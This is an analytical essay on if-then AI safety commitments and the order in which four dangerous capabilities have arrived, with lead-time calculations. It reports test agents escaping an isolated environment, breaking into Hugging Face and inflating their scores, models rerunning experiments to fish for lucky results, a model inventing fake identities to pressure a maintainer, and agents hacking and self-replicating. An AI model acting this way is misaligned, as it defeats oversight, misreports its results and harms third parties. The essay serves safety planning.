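# Designing AI safeguards that hold up whichever dangerous capability arrives first

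## Four dangerous capabilities and the safeguards meant for them

AI safeguards are measures that developers and governments take to keep AI models from causing serious harm. They range from filtering a chatbot's answers to halting the development of new models. Since 2023, the leading developers have tied their strictest safeguards to dangerous capabilities. They test each new model and add stronger protections if it has one of these capabilities.

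Four capabilities recur in these plans. Bio uplift is help that makes a person or group significantly more able to produce and use a biological weapon. Cyber offence is the ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems, up to carrying out whole attacks without human guidance. AI research automation means AI doing so much of AI research and engineering that AI progress speeds up. Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help.

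Developers drew up their first plans before anyone knew the order in which models would acquire these capabilities. A safeguard built for one capability can be useless against another, so a plan that suits the expected order may fail if a different capability comes first.

### How each capability could lead to harm

The usual bio uplift scenario involves an amateur who uses a model as an expert adviser. In the Carnegie Endowment primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep knowledge of biology. This person works in a private workshop that the model's developer never sees, and once a contagious agent is spreading from person to person, switching off the model would not stop it. For scale, Karnofsky cites an estimate that Covid-19 would cut economic output by $13.8 trillion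 by 2024. He also notes that tight controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might prevent the attack even if the model's advice were perfect.

Cyber attackers are more likely to be professionals. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a model that raises a state hacking programme with middling resources to the level of the top intelligence services, so that it can attack power and water plants at scale. The harm starts in the victims' computers, and malicious software can cross borders within hours. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that relied largely on two hacking tools, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. But defenders can use the same models to find and patch flaws, and Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyber offence than for some of the other dangers.

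Automated AI research can be dangerous without an attacker, because the developer uses one model to help build the next in the ordinary course of business. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top research teams had no more than a few hundred people each, and that a model able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. The harm starts inside the company, possibly before any outsider has used the model. It is also indirect. Faster progress could bring the other dangerous capabilities sooner, produce systems whose goals their makers do not understand, or turn a lead of a few months into a large advantage in power. Karnofsky called the most serious of these outcomes speculative and highly debatable.

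METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the clearest early picture of autonomous replication. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, imagined a rogue state or terrorist group releasing a model as a computer worm that tricks people as well as exploiting software flaws. It could grow to millions of copies and carry out cybercrime on a scale no human group could manage. With even a few human helpers, it might be impractical to shut down. In another version, the model itself copies its weights out of the company (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it). How fast the copies multiply then depends on how fast they can pay for computers or steal time on them. Google DeepMind's first definition of the capability, as quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical forum post, also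 describes a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

### The if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a given safeguard once a model reaches a described level of capability, called a threshold, or once the developer cannot show that the model falls short of it. In Karnofsky's example, the "if" is a model that gives the amateur weapon-maker a substantial chance of success. The developer may then deploy the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get weapon-making advice from it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

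People can accept an if-then commitment without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. Someone who expects it next year gets protections next year if they are right, while a sceptic expects to pay for little beyond the tests. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, and that companies make if-then commitments until regulation was ready. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, later argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments also have a practical benefit, because a company that has called it unsafe to train a model of a certain ability without certain protections has a motive to start building those protections early.

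Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such policy on September 19, 2023. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded the protections for their level. It admitted that its tests were not comprehensive. It had concentrated on the dangers it guessed were "most likely to arise first" and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests.

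Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) handled the question differently. A rise in any one category of risk was enough to trigger the company's commitments, because abilities in different fields need not improve at the same rate. Google DeepMind announced its own framework on May 17, 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The *Frontier Safety Framework* had levels for all four capabilities, but as Karnofsky pointed out, it did not fix which protections went with which level, so the company would decide case by case.

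Also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the twenty signatories had not, including all three Chinese companies that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) examined.

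Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call the companies' frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI rules. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both have developers write their own thresholds. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

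Developers have not kept to one list of capabilities, as the early policies and one revision show.

| Policy | Bio uplift | Cyber offence | AI research automation | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Covered; first area of testing | Covered; tests still to come | Only in a sketch of a later level | Covered, with sample test tasks |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Covered | Covered | Covered under "model autonomy" | Covered under "model autonomy" |
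| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered under "autonomy" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Under study, with no binding threshold |

OpenAI's 2023 list also included persuasion, which the company has since moved out of the framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. By METR's December 2025 count, policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while only some covered replication.

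The promises have changed along with the list. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It argued that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund note that the same revision dropped all mention of cyber operations without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may now think such attacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

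### The kinds of safeguard

Evaluations test whether a model has reached, or is near, a threshold. Weight security protects the model weights from theft by outsiders, employees or the model itself. Release limits restrict who outside the developer may use a model, or what they may use it for. Rules for internal use govern what a developer may do with its own models, including unreleased ones. Pauses and speed limits halt or slow training or release until protections catch up. Public defences operate outside the AI companies, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching the software that attackers would target. Outside oversight lets governments and auditors check what developers do.

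### Why the order matters

A filter on a public chatbot checks what users ask and what the model answers, and blocks exchanges about making weapons. If bio uplift arrives first, in a model sold to the public, the filter can keep amateurs from getting weapons advice. If research automation arrives first, the company's own staff will be using the model internally, where the filter isn't applied. Adding the filter there would not help much, because a filter has to tell forbidden requests from permitted ones, and the risky request ("make the next model better") is the one the company most wants the model to carry out.

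METR's examples from 2023 suggest that some dangerous capabilities are harder to safeguard against than others. For bio uplift, METR thought a developer needed reliable restrictions on use and enough security to prevent theft of the model. For replication, it emphasized very strong security, both to contain the model and to prevent theft. For AI that could rapidly accelerate AI research by automating it, METR thought sufficient protections might depend on basic scientific advances whose timing can't be predicted, and that a policy might have to prescribe an indefinite pause. Preparing for these capabilities in order of difficulty works well if they arrive in that order, but if research automation arrives first, a developer faces the hardest case before it has finished preparing for the easiest.

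Karnofsky observed that many different threats call for strong security for model weights, and that it would plausibly help against dangers nobody has yet thought of. But the strength needed varies with the threat. For a model that automates research, Karnofsky proposed security that could withstand a well-funded espionage service, which is much harder than keeping a model from terrorists.

### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

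Whether a safeguard depends on the order of arrival comes down to four questions.

1. What sets it off? A safeguard that waits for a biology test will not start when a model becomes a skilled hacker.
2. Whom does it stop? The answer might be an amateur, a criminal group, a foreign state, the developer's own staff or the model.
3. Where does it act? It may work in training, inside the company, at release or in society.
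4. How long does it take to build? This is the safeguard's lead time. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that security fit for its next level but one would need new research and several years of planning.

A commitment is order-dependent if any part of it works only when certain capabilities arrive first. For example, a developer might promise to protect model weights against foreign states once a model can guide an amateur to a biological weapon. That protection would be valuable whichever capability came first, but the trigger would not work in every case. If cyber offence arrives first, the developer has a model that foreign spies badly want and no duty yet to guard it against them. OpenAI's 2023 rule, under which any one category is enough to trigger the safeguards, fixes this kind of fault, but it cannot fix the chatbot filter, which acts in the wrong place whatever triggers it.

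An order-robust commitment, which works whichever capability comes first, tends to be more disruptive than a safeguard built for one capability. OpenAI kept its categories separate partly so that it could use narrow measures and rely less on broad, disruptive ones. This is a fair argument, since a filter for dangerous biology doesn't affect most customers, while a pause affects all of them. But it holds only if the developer sees a capability coming early enough to build the narrow measure, which depends on how good its forecasts and tests are.

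### What "first" can mean

The first arrival is whichever of the four capabilities first reaches a stated threshold, so the term means little until someone specifies the threshold and whose model has to reach it.

Dangerous capabilities can arrive in a different order in laboratories, in models on sale and in models that are free to download. The orders can differ because of the diffusion lag, which is the time between the first model with a capability and cheap or freely downloadable models that match it. For example, the leading laboratories might have automated much of their research at a time when the most dangerous freely downloadable model is a hacking aid. Research automation matters as soon as a developer has it in the laboratory. Bio uplift mostly begins to matter when outsiders can use the model, unless somebody steals the weights sooner. Once a model is free to download, its developer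 cannot recall it, and users can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests.

The order in which capabilities arrive can also depend on their severity. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, which ran from low to critical, a model counted as high if it could carry out open-ended AI engineering tasks of the kind that lead towards self-improvement. It counted as critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously or survive and replicate in the wild. On that scale, research automation at the high level comes before replication, but at the critical level the two may arrive together. Karnofsky likewise drew separate thresholds for a model that helps an amateur make a known weapon and one that helps a state develop far worse ones, and years could separate the two.

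One model may also cross several thresholds at once, since the same skills serve more than one purpose. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed five sample tasks as an early test for autonomous replication. Three were hacking exercises, including a simple worm and the theft of access keys. The fourth was to retrain an open language model to contain a hidden backdoor, which is a small piece of AI engineering, and the fifth was ordinary programming. A model that did well on them would also have shown some progress towards cyber offence and research automation. When a model crosses several thresholds together, its developer needs all the corresponding safeguards at once, and the model lacks full protection until the one that takes longest to prepare is ready.

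## The order in which the capabilities have arrived so far

Judging by the leading developers' announcements, bio uplift arrived first, in mid-2025, followed by cyber offence in 2026 and then AI research automation in November 2026. No leading developer appears to have announced that a model has crossed a threshold for autonomous replication. The table gives the main announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI. In OpenAI's framework, two levels trigger safeguards, High and the more severe Critical.

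| Date | Developer and model | Capability | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Bio uplift | Could not rule out that the model met its threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Bio uplift | Treated the model as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber offence | Treated the model as High, as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber offence | Too capable for general release, though no cyber threshold applied |
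| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber offence | Could not rule out Critical |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber offence | Met Critical |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | AI research automation | Met its threshold, judging by expected progress |

Only the last two entries are firm findings that a model or company had met a threshold, and the second depends on a forecast.

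### Bio uplift

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons such as biological ones. But Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 could do this, as the forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out.

A trial that Anthropic reported with the release helps explain why it was unsure. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet group's plans scored 25% on average, and the Opus 4 group's scored 63%. That is a large gain, but the groups were small, and producing a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

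OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs, as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

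Google DeepMind has an earlier alarm, set some way below the threshold. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered this alarm for biological and similar weapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the one for cyber offence a few months before, so the first two capabilities came in the opposite order at Google.

Laboratory evidence that AI helps novices has been weaker than the announcements might suggest. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material. Half of the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.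 The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their range ran from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

This doesn't show that the models were harmless, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and the models date from mid-2025. The effect was much larger on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. In a trial that Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions reported in 2026, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. Models seem to have improved novices' knowledge of biology well before anyone could show that they improved novices' lab work.

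Developers have found less reason for alarm at the next level up, where a model would stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of that level. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, considered the same question for the sister model, Mythos 5.1, and urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and run more trials with people. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for the higher level dated from May 2026.

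### Cyber offence

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber offence in February 2026. The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was built for programming. The rating was again a precaution, because OpenAI lacked conclusive evidence that the model could carry out whole attacks by itself.

Two months later Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of what it called a large increase in the model's capabilities. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. No if-then commitment required the restriction, because Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from its policy in February. In June the company released a successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

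The most detailed public evidence concerns OpenAI's Astra. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyber offence. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Roughly, this means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the threshold.

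OpenAI started with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%. That score may partly reflect memory, since descriptions of the flaws could have been in the model's training data. So OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. These flaws had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and wrote much less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported before and used them in a chain of exploits.

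Experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that started when someone opened a web page file, broke out of the sandbox (the walled-off area where a browser runs untrusted code), and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

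These are strong results, but OpenAI obtained at least the benchmark scores with the special access it gives to approved defenders, so an ordinary customer would not see the same performance. The published cases are narrower than the threshold, which refers to many critical systems. They cover a browser and an operating system, which are among the hardest and most important targets, but no power plant or hospital network. OpenAI may have further evidence that it did not publish.

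Before Astra was rated, OpenAI was running AI agents through another hacking test, ExploitGym, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks as a result. Astra was not involved, and it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cyber offence, so the agents were built on models with lower ratings.

### AI research automation

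The main evidence for research automation comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees between August 12 and October 29, 2026.

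The public part of the case is an index that combines the scores from many tests into one number. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

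Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. An earlier speed-up came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that these models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others, a difference that the change in method could explain. Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its index was already rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steeply as before, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of third-party notes on the model's safety report. But Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI doing the research and concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

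METR interpreted the later data differently. Its staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. They thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The 80% estimate is hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

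Anthropic's own verdict changed within days. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven progress, which the company can meet in either of two ways. A model could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI. In Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article, the sequence runs as follows:

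- By early November, Anthropic was warning investors in a filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 9 it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the accompanying safety report that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

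Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A good reason to count expectations is that test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. But outsiders cannot examine a forecast that Anthropic has not published, and the company didn't tell investors which models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research.

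A month earlier, an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had pointed the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips, without internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but its method slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement.

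Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models still couldn't fully match the human paper's results, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research.

I find it easiest to reconcile the two studies by looking at who does the choosing.

 

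Owen and Bye tested whether a model can come up with an idea, carry it out and judge the result without help. At Anthropic, people still make most of the important choices, while AI does a growing share of the work around them. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But AI can speed up progress without replacing researchers, so METR's study bears more directly on whether research automation has arrived. Epoch AI's experiment shows how far AI still has to go, though it covers only one invention.

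Later evidence has not settled the matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

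### Autonomous replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a set of replication tests called RepliBench in April 2025. It divided replication into steps: obtaining money and computers, getting a copy of the model's weights out, installing the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best models of the time could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. By the end of 2025, the institute reported success rates of around 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023.

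Models have since shown more of the necessary skills in other settings. To take over computers, a model would need to carry out attacks like Astra's on the browser and the operating system. In another test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, as Bot Mutiny also reported. But success at separate steps doesn't mean that a model can complete all of them in a row, cover its own costs and keep running while people try to shut it down.

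No developer has announced that a model crossed a replication threshold, but this is weak evidence that models can't replicate. Most developers have no threshold that would oblige them to announce a crossing, so a model could gain the ability without it appearing in the table.

### What forecasters expected

Anthropic's 2023 policy began with the dangers the company expected first, biological weapons and AI self-replication. The company was right about biology. But since then, cyber offence and research automation have each led developers to announce that a model had crossed a capability threshold or to withhold a model, and self-replication has not.

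The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, did better. In it, the leading company has a model by late 2025 that could help terrorists design biological weapons. The model is also good at hacking because it was trained to be good at programming. AI help makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. At that point, the company's safety team also finds that the model might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped.

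*AI 2027* gives the speed-up in algorithmic progress, while METR measured overall progress, which also depends on computing power, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must more than double. Suppose algorithms and computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, a threefold speed-up. If algorithms had contributed two units to computing power's one, they would now have to contribute five, a 2.5-fold speed-up. Cotra arrives at the same range, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figure and AI's share in it.

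By October 2026, Anthropic was therefore at or near the level that *AI 2027* forecast for January 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario correctly placed biology and hacking before a large speed-up in research, but research sped up slightly sooner than it predicted. It is too early to check its forecast for replication.

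Other forecasters were further off. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 highly accurate forecasters when a model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The typical expert said after 2030. When the institute published the results in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already done it.

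Surveys like this one usually cover one capability at a time, and in few, if any, have experts ranked all four by order of arrival. A five-year error on one capability is far larger than the gaps between the dates in the table, so a ranking built from separate surveys would have been little use to a developer.

### Why the record does not settle the order

Which capability arrived first depends on how severe the threshold is. Biological uplift came first if the test is whether a model might help an amateur make a known weapon. Cyber offence came first if the test is the most severe level in a company's framework. OpenAI has declared Astra Critical for cyber offence, while Anthropic judges that its models have not yet reached its higher level for biology. Google DeepMind's models also triggered its early warnings for cyber offence before those for biology.

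A capability can also arrive before it is announced. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the report, Anthropic wrote that the overall figure plausibly did exceed two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. But if they had, research automation reached its threshold at Anthropic before OpenAI gave its first warning about Astra.

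Each company also writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that what the public knows about the risks has come mainly from the companies. Outside review has found problems. In May 2026, METR concluded that a February report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied in part on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

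A developer may be unable to rule out a capability because the model is strong or because the tests are too weak to tell. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the capability in Astra to declaring the model Critical. The gap was much longer for bio uplift. In May 2025, Anthropic was uncertain about Claude Opus 4. According to the third-party notes, in April 2026 it thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold, and in June it was treating Mythos 5 as having the capability. Anthropic's plainest statement, on September 1, 2026, was that Claude Fable 5.1 could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background. OpenAI declared Astra Critical the same day.

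## How the first capability changes the arrival of the others

One dangerous capability can make another arrive sooner, or weaken the safeguards a developer was counting on to contain another. A plan that treats the four as separate problems will therefore get some of its dates wrong. The size of the error depends on which capability comes first, because the links between them differ greatly in strength and in supporting evidence.

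### Research automation brings the others forward

A developer that improves its models faster will reach its remaining thresholds sooner. A 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, describes two ways this adds to risk. Automated research can bring forward dangers that would otherwise have come later, perhaps much later. It can also reduce human oversight, so people are less likely to notice when something goes wrong. In a note on international AI projects, Forethought, a research organisation, calls the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, mainly because it speeds up the rest.

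There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, mainly METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. But IFP points out that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep progress on its current trend.

A general speed-up may not advance all three of the other capabilities equally. METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, and hacking is often one of these, since an attack either gives control of a computer or doesn't. A developer can set a model thousands of such exercises and grade them automatically. Laboratory biology is slower to practise and harder to grade. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) expect automation to come later to work that depends on human input or on experiments limited by the speed of biological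 processes. Research automation should therefore bring cyber offence forward more than bio uplift, though this conclusion is inferred rather than measured.

Biology could still be where a small speed-up does the most harm, because it would leave defenders less time when they may already be behind. IFP worries about fields where AI adds new dangers faster than defenders can develop countermeasures, such as a treatment for an engineered virus.

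Governments may also learn about new capabilities late. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures that fall behind fast-changing capabilities. It notes that government institutes were testing models only before outside release, so a rapid series of improvements inside a company could catch officials unprepared.

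### Cyber offence weakens protections and helps models replicate

An outsider who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities at once. Cyber offence can therefore sharply shorten the time before others have the same capability as the leading laboratory, though it may do little to change when that laboratory reaches a threshold. Clymer and colleagues point out that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without first recruiting skilled researchers. How likely such theft is depends on how well developers protect their weights.

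Cyber offence also makes test results harder to trust. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July first broke out of an isolated test environment, then obtained material that raised their scores. A model with that skill could also interfere with tests of its biology or replication capabilities.

The best evidence for any of the links concerns replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into other computers, install a model there and run it. The agents had to find the security flaws themselves. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and the later Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers found the rise closely followed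 improvements in hacking and programming.

The Claude models were installing Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, because they had no access to their own weights. But a small version of Qwen copied its own weights in 33% of attempts. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that in one run, after a single prompt, the small version spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

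The researchers had planted the flaws in the target computers and told the agents which machines to attack. The experiment therefore shows that hacking skill gives an agent part of what it needs to replicate. It provides much less evidence about other steps in the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, such as paying for computers and evading human control.

### Bio uplift changes little, and replication limits later safeguards

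Bio uplift has the least effect on the other three. Knowing how to grow a virus does not help a model write better code, steal weights or copy itself. The main effects are indirect and depend on how people respond. A developer that tightens its security because of biological weapons also gets some protection against theft of a model that automates research. An alarmed government might fund better testing of every kind. An actual attack could set back other safeguards if an epidemic disrupted the hiring and construction they need, but this is speculation.

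Autonomous replication affects the other capabilities because it puts copies of a model beyond the reach of later safeguards. A developer can add a filter to a model on its own computers, retrain it or switch it off, but it can't do this to a copy on a stranger's machine. Shutting down one machine also leaves the other copies running. The Decoder article notes that copies in several countries would also create severe legal problems for anyone trying to shut them down.

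Escaped copies become more dangerous if they can improve themselves. Clymer and colleagues describe systems that leave a company, acquire resources and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. These copies would need to be able to do AI research with whatever computing power they could get. If replication comes well before research automation, the copies' abilities would stay roughly where they were, but if research automation comes first, they may keep getting better. No experiment has shown a model improving itself in this way outside a developer's control.

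### How early the work must start

If one capability speeds up AI progress, a developer has less time to build the safeguard for the next. Suppose capability B would normally follow capability A by g months, and the safeguard for B takes L months to build. If A multiplies the pace of progress by a, B follows after g/a months. To have the safeguard ready when B arrives, the developer must start work at least L − g/a months before A arrives. If that number is negative, the developer can wait until g/a − L months after A arrives.

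Suppose the normal gap is 12 months and the safeguard takes 9.

| Speed-up (a) | Months from A to B | Latest start for a 9-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 12 | 3 months after A |
| 1.5 | 8 | 1 month before A |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months before A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 months before A |

Without a speed-up, a developer can wait three months after A arrives to start the work and still finish on time. If the pace of progress doubles, the developer must start three months before A arrives. Under an if-then commitment to start only when A arrives, the developer would finish three months late.

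AI may also speed up work on the safeguard. If AI makes that work 1.5 times as fast, L falls from 9 months to 6, and a developer that starts on the day A arrives finishes just in time. In general, a developer that starts that day must speed up the safeguard work by at least a × L/g, which here is 2 × 9/12, or 1.5. This is less than the speedup in AI progress only because the safeguard originally took 9 months and the normal gap is 12. If the two were equal, the safeguard work would have to speed up as much as AI progress does.

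Many real safeguards take longer than nine months to prepare. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend for automated AI research need more than two years of preparation. If L is 24 months and the normal gap is 12, doubling the pace of progress shortens the gap to six months, so work would have to start 18 months before A. A developer that waited for A would need AI to speed up work on the safeguard fourfold.

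The answer depends heavily on the speed-up, which nobody knows precisely. In the nine-month example, the developer has no time to spare once progress is about a third faster than normal. At a speed-up of 1.1, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, the developer has almost two months to spare. At 2.9, the high end, the developer must start work almost five months before A arrives.

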